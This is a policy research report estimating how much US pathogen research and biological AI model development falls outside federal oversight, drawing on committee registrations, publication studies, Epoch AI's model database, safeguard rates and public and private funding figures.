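Companies can also set up these committees voluntarily, and GAO wrote in 2009 that many did. A company's registration alone would not establish whether it receives federal money. It might have an NIH grant, in which case the 2026 policy would partly cover its privately funded life-science projects. Or it might have no federal money and follow the Guidelines because investors, insurers or university partners expect it to.

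A registration also does not mean that the company works with pathogens. Recombinant DNA is a basic tool of biotechnology, and a company that makes an enzyme in harmless bacteria may have a committee. Wolinetz notes that the Guidelines also increasingly deal with human gene therapy. A count of companies with committees would therefore include many with little relevance to pathogen oversight.

The count would miss other relevant companies. If a firm studies a natural virus without altering its DNA or RNA, the current Guidelines do not require a committee to review the work, even if the firm has NIH funding. Many committees review infectious disease research anyway, but Wolinetz attributes this to institutions' own policies and says it depends heavily on their resources. The replacement NIH proposed in August 2026 would cover unmodified disease agents at institutions NIH supports. This would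 make the committees more informative about pathogen research, but participation would remain voluntary for companies without NIH support.

There is little evidence about how many companies take part. Wolinetz cites a 2004 National Research Council report as suggesting that voluntary compliance is high, but the biotechnology industry has grown enormously since then. GAO refers to "many companies" without giving a rate. Calculating one would require the number of companies doing work that the Guidelines address and the number with committees. The registrations provide only the number with committees.

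A registered committee does show that an individual company has accepted some outside standard. But NIH is not a regulatory agency, and it is unclear whether it can enforce the Guidelines on research it does not fund. A company that receives no federal money could drop its committee without losing a grant.

### Counting published studies

Publications can reveal pathogen research whether or not a laboratory has registered with anyone. The broadest recent attempt to find such research through publications is by Schuerger, Batalis and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Global Gain-of-Function Research Landscape*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They looked for studies that increased a pathogen's ability to cause disease (gain of function) or decreased it (loss of function), because scientists use the same methods for both and often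 can't predict which will result.

The researchers searched PubMed, a database of about 37 million biomedical citations and abstracts, for experimental articles from 2000 onward with subject tags for animals and for viruses, infections or other pathogens. This left 159,227 candidate articles, too many to read, so they wrote 201 rules of thumb for labeling them automatically. For example, the word "recombinant" counted as a sign of relevant research, and "human trial" as a sign against it. They then used the labels to train a machine-learning classifier.

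The result was about 7,000 papers published between 2000 and mid-2022. Researchers at American institutions contributed to about 53 percent of them, and researchers at Chinese institutions to about 21 percent. Papers with authors in both countries count toward both figures. About two-thirds of the papers involved more than one institution, so a paper with an author at an American institution may describe experiments done outside the United States.

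After checking samples of the classifier's work, experts estimated that it found 80 percent of the relevant papers and that 58 percent of the papers it selected were relevant. Schuerger and colleagues describe the 7,000 both as papers that the classifier found and as an estimate of papers that meet their definition. If the classifier selected 7,000 papers, about 4,100 were relevant, and adding the relevant papers it missed would bring the total to about 5,100. The country shares should be more reliable than the total because they are based on papers that experts had read.

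For a sample of 488 papers, the experts recorded the type of pathogen, the methods, any animals used, the recommended biosafety level, any connection to vaccines and the authors' institutions. They did not record funders, so the study can't show how much of this research received federal money. The 53 percent figure is only the American share of published work.

The definition is also much wider than dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research under the 2026 policy. It includes weakening a virus to make a vaccine and adapting a microbe to infect mice for drug tests. Nearly twice as many studies involved a loss of function as a gain, and 29 percent of papers included both. Counting all 7,000 papers as dangerous experiments would seriously exaggerate the number.

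The sample still suggests that a complete census of high-containment laboratories could miss most research that alters pathogens. About 68 percent of the papers involved pathogens for which guidance recommends BSL-2 or a slightly stricter version of it, and only 25 percent involved BSL-3 pathogens. Much of the missed research would be low-risk, but the biosafety level recommended for the original microbe may be too low for an altered one.

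### Using acknowledgements to identify funders

Authors normally thank their funders at the end of a paper, and PubMed records many of the grants. An analyst could search the acknowledgements of the CSET papers for federal agencies and calculate the share that named none.

This method would come closer than the others to measuring research without federal money, but it would still count partly covered projects together with uncovered ones. Suppose an analyst finds 100 American papers on altered pathogens. Sixty-five acknowledge a federal grant, 25 come from universities and name only foundations or other private sources, and 10 have only company authors and name no outside funder. Thirty-five percent of the papers therefore acknowledge no federal source. But if the universities all receive other federal life-science money, at most 10 percent describe uncovered projects, and fewer if some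 of the companies have federal contracts for other work.

Acknowledgements are imperfect evidence of who funded a study. Authors sometimes omit a grant, and they may thank an agency that paid only for one technician or piece of equipment. A company that pays its own scientists may have no outside funder to thank, so the analyst would have to identify it from the authors' addresses. Papers with both university and company authors would need closer reading to establish who paid for the experiment and where it happened.

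### Why publications undercount companies

University scientists need publications to win grants and promotions, but company scientists may not, and their employers may want to keep results from competitors. Schuerger and colleagues say this limits their study, because industry researchers may choose not to publish to protect intellectual property.

National figures are consistent with a growing gap between the research companies do and what they publish. The number of American articles with business authors, across all fields, fell 12 percent, from 58,346 in 2008 to 51,293 in 2023. Business R&D spending grew over that period, and by 57 percent between 2018 and 2022 alone, before adjusting for inflation. Companies therefore published fewer articles per dollar of R&D. Much of the new spending went to software and product development, which generate few scientific articles, so the figures don't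 prove that drug companies in particular have become more secretive.

The possible error is large. Let *s* be companies' share of published studies, and let *k* be the number of times likelier a university study is to reach publication than a company study. Companies' share of all studies, published or not, is:

*ks* / (*ks* + 1 − *s*)

In the example of 100 papers, companies produced 10 percent. If a university study is twice as likely as a company study to be published, companies' share of all studies is 18 percent. If it is four times as likely, their share is 31 percent. Publications alone can't show which value of *k* is right.

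A trend in publications is no more reliable. If companies did the same amount of pathogen research but published less of it, their measured share would fall even though more of their work was outside public view. Patents and filings with drug regulators might reveal some of this research, but companies usually produce them only for commercially promising projects.

### Whether private enhancement work is rare or unseen

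Much of the disagreement about private work concerns experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous to the public. One view is that such experiments are rare everywhere. An expert quoted in Upworthy Science's *Are the gains from gain-of-function research worth the risks?* called research that might create a potential pandemic pathogen a "very, very, very small subset" of life science. The article reported that since 2017 only three projects, all on influenza, had met the criteria for special review by the health department.

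Those three projects are reasonable evidence that such work was rare among projects seeking the department's money, at least under its narrow criteria. They are almost no evidence about companies, because the review existed to guide federal funding decisions and would not have included projects paid for by investors, however many there were.

The select agent program offers better evidence, because its rules apply to companies too. Registrants need advance approval for three kinds of experiment: giving a listed agent certain forms of drug resistance, making DNA that encodes the most lethal toxins, and combining SARS-CoV-2 with virulence factors from the original SARS virus (or the reverse). In 2024, all registrants together submitted two such requests, both involving botulinum neurotoxin. There would probably have been more if companies often wanted to make listed bacteria resistant to treatment.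 However, the three categories do not cover making a listed virus more transmissible, or work with unlisted agents other than the SARS combinations.

Commercial incentives also suggest that the work is rare. A company earns nothing from a more transmissible virus in itself, and an accident could ruin it. The older study of spending by field of medicine found that infectious disease attracts relatively little private money. No company is registered to work at BSL-4.

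Companies have practical reasons to alter pathogens. Schuerger and colleagues describe how a scientist with a new antiviral drug might adapt a virus to infect mice before testing the drug in people. Other scientists produce drug-resistant viruses to learn why treatment sometimes fails. Both kinds of experiment are ordinary in drug development and can involve a gain of function in the broad sense. Most would probably not meet the 2026 definition of DGOF research, which also requires the potential for serious harm to society. People can therefore disagree about how common private gain-of-function work is because they use different definitions.

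The case that dangerous private work may go unseen rests mostly on gaps in the records. No agency has a full list of laboratories, and companies need not publish. The Congressional Research Service says that rules for reporting laboratory accidents vary with the agent and the source of funding, and that no single repository collects the reports. A risky private project could therefore escape notice, but these gaps are not evidence that one has.

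Private work that modifies pathogens in some way almost certainly occurs regularly, but private work that could start a pandemic is probably uncommon. Confidence in the second judgment should be low because it is inferred from incentives and partial records rather than from a survey of companies. The annual reports required by the 2026 policy will add information about private projects at federally funded institutions, but companies without federal life-science money need not file them. Asking companies about specific kinds of experiment in a confidential survey would provide more direct evidence.

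### The estimate of one-quarter

Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, estimated in a 2023 study cited by the Congressional Research Service that the private sector conducts one-quarter of American research on human pathogens.

The estimate sorts research by who performs it. A company's work under an NIH contract counts toward the quarter, while a university study funded by a drug company counts toward the other three-quarters. This may help explain why the figure is lower than earlier ones based on who funded the research. By one count, private sources paid for a little under half of infectious disease research in 2005, but that count also included spending on drug development.

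Institutions without federal life-science money probably perform at most about a quarter of human pathogen research. Almost all university research takes place at institutions that have such money, so most uncovered work must be in the private sector. The uncovered share of the national total is about 19 percent if companies with federal life-science funds perform a quarter of the private sector's pathogen research, and 12.5 percent if they perform half. The estimate may leave out nonprofit institutes funded entirely by donations, since "private sector" may refer only to companies. In that case, the upper limit would be higher than a quarter.

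The estimate also excludes research on pathogens that affect only animals or plants, which the 2026 policy covers. It can't be converted into a percentage for DGOF research, because private laboratories could perform a quarter of all human pathogen research but a much smaller or larger share of the dangerous experiments. The registrations, laboratory counts and CSET papers don't support a percentage for DGOF research.

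## Counting AI models for biology and who builds them

Universities build most published AI models for biology, but companies build a much larger share of the best-known ones. Both findings come from a 2026 database of 1,196 models by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. The database identifies developers but not funders. Knowing the funders would help little in measuring oversight, because the July 2026 policy mostly does not cover computer-only design, whether or not the government pays for it.

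Training a model doesn't require select agent registration or a high-containment laboratory, so laboratory records don't help count this work, and published papers are the main evidence.

### From 34,000 papers to 1,196 models

Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, commissioned the database. It covers models released since about September 2024 that design proteins, small molecules, genetic sequences, vaccines and viral vectors (viruses that carry genes into cells), or that predict the properties of pathogens. It also includes general-purpose biology models, AI agents that help with biological research, and frontier large language models (LLMs), the most capable general AI systems of the time, such as GPT-5.2.

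Epoch AI built the list in five steps:

1. Its researchers searched three databases of papers and preprints (Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex and ChemRxiv), which produced roughly 34,000 candidate papers. They added important models they already knew about by hand.
2. A language model, GPT-5-mini, read each title and abstract and answered "yes," "no" or "maybe" to whether the paper described training a relevant model. Papers marked "maybe" stayed in, because losing a relevant paper was worse than reading an irrelevant one.
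3. A language model then screened the full texts. The researchers could not retrieve 643 papers automatically. They downloaded 478 of these by hand and dropped the other 165, which they would have had to buy one by one.
4. Another language model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, extracted each model's name, category, size, training data, availability and safeguards, with quotations from the paper as evidence.
5. Researchers checked every field for 72 models they considered "notable," and checked all entries that reported safeguards.

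The other 1,124 entries rely on AI extraction, except for the safeguard checks. The process suits a broad survey of recent work, but the starting date excludes many older models that biologists still use.

An earlier dataset from the same group, described in Epoch AI's *Biology AI Models Documentation*, contained 368 models in June 2025. It came mainly from a literature review and concentrated on historically important and recent significant models. The difference between 368 and 1,196 therefore doesn't measure the field's growth, and comparing the developers in the two datasets would not show whether companies' share has changed.

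### Who builds the models

Universities produced the vast majority of the 1,196 models, followed by research institutes and then corporations, according to Epoch AI. The United States and China together account for most of them. The United Kingdom, Canada, Germany and Switzerland come next, well behind. Among the 72 notable models, corporations are far more prominent and the American share is higher.

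These rankings depend on affiliations, which are available for only 865 of the 1,196 models (72 percent). The missing affiliations probably don't change the finding about universities. If universities helped build at least 599 of the 865 (69 percent), they helped build a majority of all 1,196, even if they had no part in the other 331. "Vast majority" suggests that their share is at least that high.

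The gap matters more for estimating companies' share. If companies hypothetically built 90 of the 865 models, their share of the full database could be from 8 to 35 percent, depending on who built the other 331.

*AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a weekend hackathon, gives a rough American share for protein engineering, one of the two largest categories. The team started with 361 protein models in Epoch AI's data and traced 103 to a country by the corresponding author's institution. Of those, 42 (41 percent) were American and 11 were British. The 103 seem to be the models that the team could match across two datasets, not a random sample, so the 41 percent is weak evidence about the rest. Depending on where the untraced models came from, the American share of all 361 could be anywhere from 12 to 83 percent.

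Assigning a model to one country can also be misleading. At least 249 of the 865 models with affiliation data (29 percent) involved organizations from more than one country. Epoch AI records where an organization has its headquarters, so a model built by an American company's London office may count as American. The hackathon team used the corresponding author instead, so a joint project between Boston and Toronto would count under only one country.

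### Why companies stand out among the notable models

A model could qualify as notable if its creators were noteworthy in biology or AI, if its paper had more than 100 citations or appeared in *Nature* or *Science*, or if its code had more than 1,000 stars on GitHub, a site where developers share software. The researchers could also add models at their own discretion. These criteria mostly measure reputation and attention, and they favor well-known companies. The instructions for the extraction model named eight companies as notable creators, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but only six universities, along with several research institutes. Models from most other universities would have to qualify another way.

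Frontier LLMs raise the corporate share because well-resourced companies dominate their development. Judging from the percentages that Epoch AI reports for safeguards, the database contains about 22 of them. All 22 are very likely notable, which would make them 31 percent of the notable set but only 2 percent of the full one. If, for example, companies built 40 of the 72 notable models (56 percent), including all 22 LLMs, their share without the LLMs would be 18 of 50 (36 percent).

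Publication habits probably matter too. Companies have less reason than universities to publish routine work, so they may publish only the few tools that might attract customers, investors or staff. Their published models would then be unusually prominent, even if the average corporate model were no better than the average academic one.

The notable set helps identify widely known systems, but the full set is a better starting point for oversight because an obscure model can still deserve scrutiny. Most models are small, with tens of millions to a few billion parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training). The largest training runs for biology-specific models use about a hundredth of the computing power of frontier AI training. Epoch AI thinks progress depends more on the availability and quality of data than on computing power. A little-known university group with good data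 could therefore build a model that matters for biosecurity without a large budget.

However, most models in the full set have little to do with pathogens. Protein engineering and small-molecule design make up nearly half of the set, and much of that work is for drug discovery. A count meant to inform oversight would need to select models by what they can do.

### A count based on dangerous capabilities

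RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, selected tools that way for their 2025 Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools. They found 1,131 tools from 76 countries in eight categories and chose 57 state-of-the-art tools from 24 countries for detailed assessment (Zakaria, 2026, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*). *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) gives the total as 1,107, a difference too small to affect any conclusion here. Epoch AI adapted its categories from the index, so the two projects cover similar kinds of work.

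RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* assessed each of the 57 tools for maturity, availability and capabilities that could be misused, and combined the results into a composite score. It rated 13 tools (23 percent) "red," indicating high concern, and 15 (26 percent) "amber," which calls for case-by-case follow-up. The other 29 needed no immediate action.

The researchers chose the 57 tools because they were advanced, so the rate among ordinary tools is probably lower than 23 percent. The assessment therefore doesn't support applying that rate to all 1,131 tools, which would give about 260 high-concern tools.

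Eight of the 13 red tools were fully open source. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites this as evidence that malicious actors could obtain capable tools. But easy access could contribute to a high score, so some association between openness and a red rating is built into the method. More informatively, Chan and colleagues report no correlation in the index between misuse-relevant capabilities and accessibility, so developers apparently weren't restricting the more worrying tools any more than the others.

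The United States ranks first among contributors in the index and the United Kingdom third, according to Manlangit and colleagues. They also note that protein engineering had the most tools in need of immediate action. The index does not name the 57 tools, an omission they interpret as a precaution against misuse. Outsiders therefore can't determine whether universities or companies built the 13 red tools, or whether federal grants supported any of them.

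RAND could answer both questions without naming a tool. It is developing a successor, the Risk Index Observatory, that will track new tools continuously. RAND will publish high-level summaries and give trusted government audiences more detailed assessments. If it also recorded each tool's developer and funders, it could report how many high-concern tools come from institutions that receive federal life-science funding. With only 13 red tools, a breakdown by country, category and developer might still identify some of them, so RAND would have to publish broad totals or wait for a larger sample.

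### What counts as one model, and what goes uncounted

About a fifth of the models in the 2026 database (253) are fine-tuned, meaning that developers further trained an existing model on a smaller, specialized dataset. Each fine-tuned model counts as one entry, like a model trained from scratch. If a paper introduces official small and large versions of a model, each version gets its own entry.

The most common starting point is ESM-2, a protein model from Meta, which developers used as the base for 58 of the fine-tuned models. Suppose a company releases one protein model and five university groups each adapt it for a different task. Universities then built five of the six models, or 83 percent, although the company built the only original one. The 83 percent is better for estimating how many research groups a rule would need to reach. But the five adaptations were possible only because the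 company released its model, and a rule that applied only to universities would not cover that release.

Removing every fine-tuned model would leave 943 entries, but that would exclude too many models if the goal is to assess risk. Fine-tuning can give a general model a specialized ability it lacked before.

Models that companies never publish are a larger problem. Epoch AI says it has limited insight into what biotechnology and drug companies build for their own use. A drug company might train a model on years of private laboratory results and have no reason to describe it publicly. The federal business survey can't fill this gap because it measures spending on AI and biotechnology separately and doesn't count models. The true corporate share of biological AI models is therefore probably higher than the published figure, but nobody knows by how much.

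Even for published models, neither dataset has a column for funders. The 2026 database covers authors, organizations, training data and citations, but not grants or sponsors. The older dataset classifies developers by where the authors work, and a model counts as a collaboration between industry and academia only if at least 30 percent of the authors come from each. A paper with eight university authors and two company authors would not qualify, even if the company had paid for the whole project.

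Organizations can also use models they did not build. About 58 percent of the models in the 2026 database have public code for running them, and 23 percent have public weights (the learned values that let others run or adapt a model). A company with no federal money can download a model that a university developed with an NIH grant and use it without taking on any of the university's duties.

### Safeguards and risk assessments

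Of the 1,196 models, 3.2 percent have a documented safeguard against misuse and 2.5 percent have a documented pre-release risk assessment. Epoch AI counted a safeguard only if the developers described a concrete action, such as removing dangerous sequences from the training data, blocking harmful outputs or restricting who could use the model. A statement that the benefits outweighed the risks did not qualify.

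The group also looked for risk-related evaluations, its term for tests of whether a model could perform a dangerous task. The table gives approximate numbers of models, calculated from its percentages.

| | Frontier LLMs | All other models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models in the database | 22 | 1,174 | 1,196 |
| With a documented safeguard | 21 | 17 | 38 (3.2%) |
| With a risk assessment before release | 18 | 12 | 30 (2.5%) |
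| With a risk-related evaluation before release | 19 | 9 | 28 (2.3%) |

Frontier LLMs account for more than half of the models with safeguards. Among the other models, 1.4 percent have safeguards and about 1 percent have a risk assessment.

These rates may be slightly too low. Researchers checked every reported safeguard by hand, which would remove false reports, but outside the notable set nobody systematically checked for safeguards that the language model had missed. Some developers may also have described their precautions on a website and not in the paper. Many of the models could pose little danger, and their developers may have had no reason to add safeguards, so a low rate across all models is less worrying than the same rate among high-risk models.

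The share of models with safeguards has probably not risen much. Villalobos and Atanasov, in Epoch AI's 2025 announcement of its older dataset, reported that fewer than 3 percent of more than 360 models had safeguards. The newer database's slightly higher figure of 3.2 percent may not reflect a real increase, because the datasets include different kinds of models and the 22 frontier LLMs have a large effect on the later figure.

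None of these percentages measures oversight. A safeguard is something a developer does to a model or its release, often voluntarily. Oversight means someone outside the project can require a review, set conditions or stop the work. A company with no federal life-science money may add several safeguards to a model that the July 2026 policy does not cover, while a university that must follow the policy may release a model without any.

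Safeguards also might not work. Epoch AI did not judge their effectiveness, and it notes that if developers leave dangerous data out of training but release the weights, someone else can fine-tune the model on that data. Counting models with safeguards as "overseen" would therefore combine developers' own precautions, some of them easy to reverse, with outside control.

Outside control over biological design models was already weak before the July policy. In April 2026, Manlangit and colleagues reviewed 14 US laws, policies and guidance documents that might apply to protein design. They found no enforceable requirement that took effect before someone tried to make a physical product. For example, the federal framework for screening synthetic DNA orders applies when a customer orders a sequence, not when a model generates it. The review was quick and had no independent legal check, but its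 conclusion also fits the July policy, which mainly concerns biological agents.

### Applying the July 2026 policy

Imagine 100 biological AI models that American teams built entirely on computers within the United States. Federal grants paid for 50 of them, all at universities. Universities with other federal life-science funds built another 30 with private money. Companies without federal life-science money built the remaining 20. The share "outside" depends on what the count is meant to capture:

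| Meaning of "outside" | Models outside, of 100 |
|---|---|
| The developer has no federal life-science money | 20 |
| No federal money paid for the model | 50 |
| Neither the policy's funding ban nor its government-wide review applies | 100 |

Counted by funder, 50 percent of the models fall outside federal oversight, but none are subject to the policy's strongest requirements. A university model funded by an NIH grant and a company model funded by investors may both go ahead without government-wide review.

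The universities, unlike the companies, must evaluate all their life-science research, so they might give all 80 of their models at least a brief internal check. The share of models outside oversight is 20 percent if internal evaluation counts as oversight, and 100 percent if only government-wide review or a ban counts.

The share outside would be smaller if some teams planned to make what their models designed. If ten of the federally funded projects included plans to build altered viruses that met either of the policy's DGOF definitions, the ban or the review requirement would apply to those ten, and 90 would remain outside. Some projects already combine design and laboratory work. Chan and colleagues report that researchers used the genomic models Evo and Evo 2 to design complete genomes for bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and then produced 16 viable ones. A virus that infects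 only bacteria would be unlikely to count as DGOF, but a project that followed the same steps with a human virus might.

A computational project with foreign collaborators could also fall under the ban if part of the work takes place in what the policy calls a country of concern. Among models with affiliation data, 29 percent involve organizations from several countries, so at most that share could be affected, if those data are complete. Most of those collaborations may involve no country of concern, and many involve no American institution. The database records where organizations are headquartered, not where people did the work, so it can't establish whether part of a particular project took place in a country of concern.

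The database doesn't record laboratory experiments, so it can't separate computer-only projects from those that also made or tested something. An analyst could read a random sample of the papers to find out which projects included laboratory work, who provided the funding where the database doesn't list it, and where the authors were employed. With 200 American models in the sample, the analyst could estimate the share that acknowledged federal money to within about seven percentage points. The papers would not show whether a team later asked an agency for money to build one of its designs, since that information is in grant proposals.

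## Who pays for AI-driven biology

The available figures can't establish what share of American spending on AI for biology is private. Estimates of NIH's AI spending range from $289 million to $6.3 billion for the same fiscal year, depending on the definition, and most companies don't publish comparable figures. Databases of biological AI models list developers but not funders, so an estimate has to start from budgets, grant records and announcements.

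### NIH's spending under four definitions

The narrowest figure comes from NITRD, a federal program that coordinates agencies' computing research. NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) puts NIH's budget for "core AI" at $290.3 million in fiscal 2024 and an estimated $289.2 million in fiscal 2025. NITRD defines core AI as R&D with a primary emphasis on AI.

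NITRD has also tracked an "AI crosscut," which covers AI within research that is mainly about something else. A project to invent a new machine-learning method would be core AI, while a dementia study that uses machine learning to read brain scans would probably be crosscut. For fiscal 2025, NIH requested $309 million for core AI and $808 million for the crosscut, according to Federal Budget IQ.

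NIH also began tracking machine learning and AI as a separate spending category in fiscal 2019. *National Institutes of Health–Funded Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research, 2019‐2023* (Le, Morrison and colleagues) adds up the grant records in that category. Funding rose from $0.6 billion in 2019 to $2.3 billion in 2023, and the number of active projects rose from 1,229 to 3,449. The paper's totals are higher than the ones NIH publishes because they include overhead, subprojects and supplements.

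Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) made the broadest count in *An Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in NIH-Funded Research*. They gave a language model the titles, abstracts and subject terms of 58,746 NIH projects from fiscal 2025 and told it to select those in which AI had a substantive role, beyond ordinary statistics. It selected 9,363, or 15.9 percent. The selected projects' average award was $675,129, which implies a total of $6.3 billion.

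| Measure of NIH's AI spending | Fiscal year | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core AI | 2025, estimated | $289 million | Research mainly about AI |
| Core AI and crosscut | 2025, requested | $1.12 billion | Also AI within other research |
| NIH's spending category, from grant records | 2023 | $2.3 billion | Projects that NIH classifies as AI or machine learning |
| Projects with a substantive AI role | 2025 | $6.3 billion | The full award for each project |

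The $6.3 billion includes a great deal of money spent on things other than AI. If a $700,000 cancer project spends $50,000 on a data scientist and the rest on patients and laboratory work, the whole $700,000 counts. The core figure undercounts, because it leaves out most of the projects in which biologists use AI. Neither figure separates out spending on the biological AI models that concern biosecurity experts. Nananukul and Kejriwal's total includes software that plans radiotherapy and predicts patients' risk of disease, and only 1,024 of the projects (10.9 percent) concern infectious disease.

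Federal support for AI in medicine has grown. Le and colleagues found that funding in the NIH category rose by 233 percent after inflation between 2019 and 2023, while the agency's budget rose by 12 percent. Some of that growth may come from scientists adding machine learning to studies they would have done anyway.

NIH changed its method in 2025 to reduce double counting, so some categories appear to shrink that year even though spending did not (NIH 2026). Where the change alters a figure by 2 percent or more, NIH gives recalculated figures for 2023 and 2024, and a trend that extends to 2025 should use those. NIH has long noted that the categories also overlap, so adding the AI category to the one for infectious disease would count some projects twice.

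### The Genesis Mission and the National Science Foundation

The Genesis Mission is a federal effort to use AI in science, led by the White House and built around the computers and laboratories of the Department of Energy (DOE). The executive order that launched it in November 2025 committed no money, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). By July 2026, the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) described commitments from more than 15 agencies.

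That $5 billion covers all 18 research challenges in the announcement. By a generous count, seven are mainly about biology or medicine, including childhood cancer, drug discovery and early detection of biological threats. The others include the power grid, microelectronics and nuclear weapons materials. The announcement doesn't divide the money among the challenges.

NIH's part is clearer but still hard to convert into annual spending. NIH's *Statement on the Launch of the Bio Genesis Mission* (2026) cites "more than $1.2 billion" for related challenge areas, but that figure combines money already obligated in fiscal 2026 with money planned for fiscal 2027. Much of it may overlap with the NIH totals above, so adding it to them could count the same money twice.

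DOE made its first Genesis awards in December 2025, worth over $320 million across all fields, according to insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025). In March 2026, DOE (2026) invited applications for another $293 million, and in July it selected 278 projects.

DOE Office of Science's *The Genesis Mission* (2026) lists the 58 projects that the department's biological and environmental program supports. Only 13 fall under biotechnology, compared with 26 on predicting water supplies. The biotechnology projects include AI-designed enzymes, synthetic genomes and viruses that infect bacteria. Three more projects, listed under critical minerals, would design proteins or other molecules that bind metals.

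The list gives no dollar amounts, but the terms of the competition set rough limits. According to MeriTalk, small awards are worth $500,000 to $750,000 over nine months, and large ones $6 million to $15 million over three years. If the 278 projects share $293 million, the average is just over $1 million, so most must be small. Thirteen awards of that average size would total about $14 million. If all 13 were large awards at the maximum, they would total $195 million, or $65 million a year. DOE says selection doesn't commit it to fund a project.

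These small sums could still extend federal oversight to companies. Universities lead all 13 biotechnology projects, but four have company partners: Profluent Bio, Dayhoff Labs, and the chipmakers Cerebras and NVIDIA. Any partner that receives part of an award as federal life-science funding would take on an institution's duties under the July 2026 policy.

The National Science Foundation (NSF) has a larger core AI budget than NIH, an estimated $549.4 million in fiscal 2025, but that figure covers all fields of science. NSF is also investing $400 million over four years in 20 "programmable cloud lab" sites, according to Fierce Biotech. Scientists would use these labs remotely, with machines running the experiments. Not all of that $100 million a year will go to biology.

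### Money announced, raised and spent

Federal budget figures normally cover one year, while private figures usually describe what an organization has promised or raised, and an announcement can cover one year or ten. Companies may not spend investors' money right away, and some of it goes to rent, lawyers and clinical trials.

Suppose a start-up raises $300 million to last three years, a foundation promises $500 million over ten years, and a federal agency spends $200 million every year. In an average year, the start-up spends $100 million and the foundation $50 million, so private funders provide 43 percent of the money. Adding the headline figures would overstate their share at 80 percent.

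A partnership announced in October 2026 shows how much the mixture matters in practice. Biohub's *International, cross-sector collaboration commits nearly $2 billion to build foundational data* (2026) describes $1.8 billion for open data to train models that predict how cells behave. Biohub is a research organization funded by Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg. The total has four parts:

| Contributor | Amount | Kind of money |
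|---|---|---|
| Biohub | $500 million | A commitment first announced in April 2026 |
| DOE | More than $500 million | Planned spending over five years, including computing and laboratory measurement |
| NIH | More than $500 million | Past federal spending on datasets that NIH will contribute |
| Google DeepMind, Isomorphic Labs and Meta | $300 million | A new joint commitment |

Private sources supply $800 million, or 44 percent of the project's funding, if NIH's contribution is counted. But that contribution is money the government has already spent, and NIH (2026) announced no new sum for the project. Without NIH's contribution, the private share is 62 percent.

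The private share in any one year could differ again because DOE's money covers five years and the announcement gives no schedule for the private contributions. If private funders spend their $800 million over three years while DOE spends $100 million a year, they would supply 73 percent of the new money in those years. If they spend it over ten years, they would supply 44 percent until DOE's money ends.

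Federal announcements can mislead in the same way. Skinner (2026) wrote that DOE's 278 Genesis projects would share up to $5 billion, but that is the White House's total for more than 15 agencies. MeriTalk reports that $293 million is available for the projects. Using the larger figure would overstate their federal support by a factor of about 17 and understate the private share.

### What companies and philanthropies have promised

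Some of the largest private sums went to companies that design drugs with AI. Xaira Therapeutics started in April 2024 with more than $1 billion that investors had promised but not necessarily paid. Isomorphic Labs, a London company that grew out of Google DeepMind, raised $600 million from outside investors in March 2025. Neither figure is an annual research budget, and Isomorphic's should count as American spending only if the work takes place in the United States.

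Adding announced funding rounds and partnerships together can also count the same dollars twice. If Isomorphic pays for its part of the Biohub partnership with money from its 2025 funding round, a total that includes both would overstate private support.

Acquisitions cause a different problem because the purchase price does not pay for experiments. The *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, notes that Anthropic bought Coefficient Bio, a start-up that uses AI to discover drugs. Press reports valued the deal at $400 million. That amount, in cash or stock, goes to the start-up's owners and reflects what Anthropic thinks the business is worth.

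Established drug companies mostly announce partnerships. In January 2026, Eli Lilly and NVIDIA said they would invest up to $1 billion over five years in a joint AI laboratory, an average of at most $200 million a year between them. NTI notes that Pfizer has an agreement with Boltz, which develops biological AI models, to train models on Pfizer's private data. The data may be worth more than any cash payment because few other developers can get them, but spending totals would probably not include them.

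Philanthropic commitments can be just as large. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) announced in 2024 that it would spend $500 million over ten years on AI in the life sciences, an average of $50 million a year. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organization in California, started in 2021 with $650 million in donations for all its research, not just AI. Of Biohub's $500 million, $400 million is for new technology, such as microscopes that can image millions of cells in living tissue, and $100 million is for research at other institutions.

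Much philanthropic money goes to institutions where federal rules already apply. In September 2026, the Fund for Science and Technology, a foundation created from the estate of Microsoft cofounder Paul Allen, gave $95 million for AI models that design biological tools. The recipients are the University of Washington, the Allen Institute and Fred Hutch Cancer Center (UW Medicine, *AI BioDesign project aims to adapt nature’s design rules*, 2026). The university has federal life-science grants, so federal rules cover at least part of its work on the project.

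### Who paid for AlphaFold, ESM, Evo and RFdiffusion

Most of the four influential model families examined here had several kinds of support, so tracing the funding of well-known models may not be easier than adding up budgets.

AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is the closest to a purely corporate project. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) was written almost entirely by employees of DeepMind, now Google DeepMind. One coauthor at Seoul National University acknowledged South Korean research grants. But AlphaFold was trained on the Protein Data Bank, an archive of protein structures that scientists had worked out over decades, often with public grants. NSF, NIH and DOE fund the archive's American data center.

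A corporation, venture investors and a philanthropy have each paid for research on the ESM protein models. Meta developed ESM-2, and former members of its team then founded EvolutionaryScale, which raised $142 million from investors in 2024 and released ESM3. Biohub, a philanthropy, has since acquired EvolutionaryScale. The models' training data came from public databases of protein sequences, including UniProt, which receives NIH money.

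The Arc Institute and university scientists developed Evo, a family of models trained on DNA. NVIDIA supplied computing for Evo 2, and some of its researchers worked on the model with scientists from Stanford and two University of California campuses. The first Evo was trained partly on virus and plasmid sequences from databases at DOE's Joint Genome Institute.

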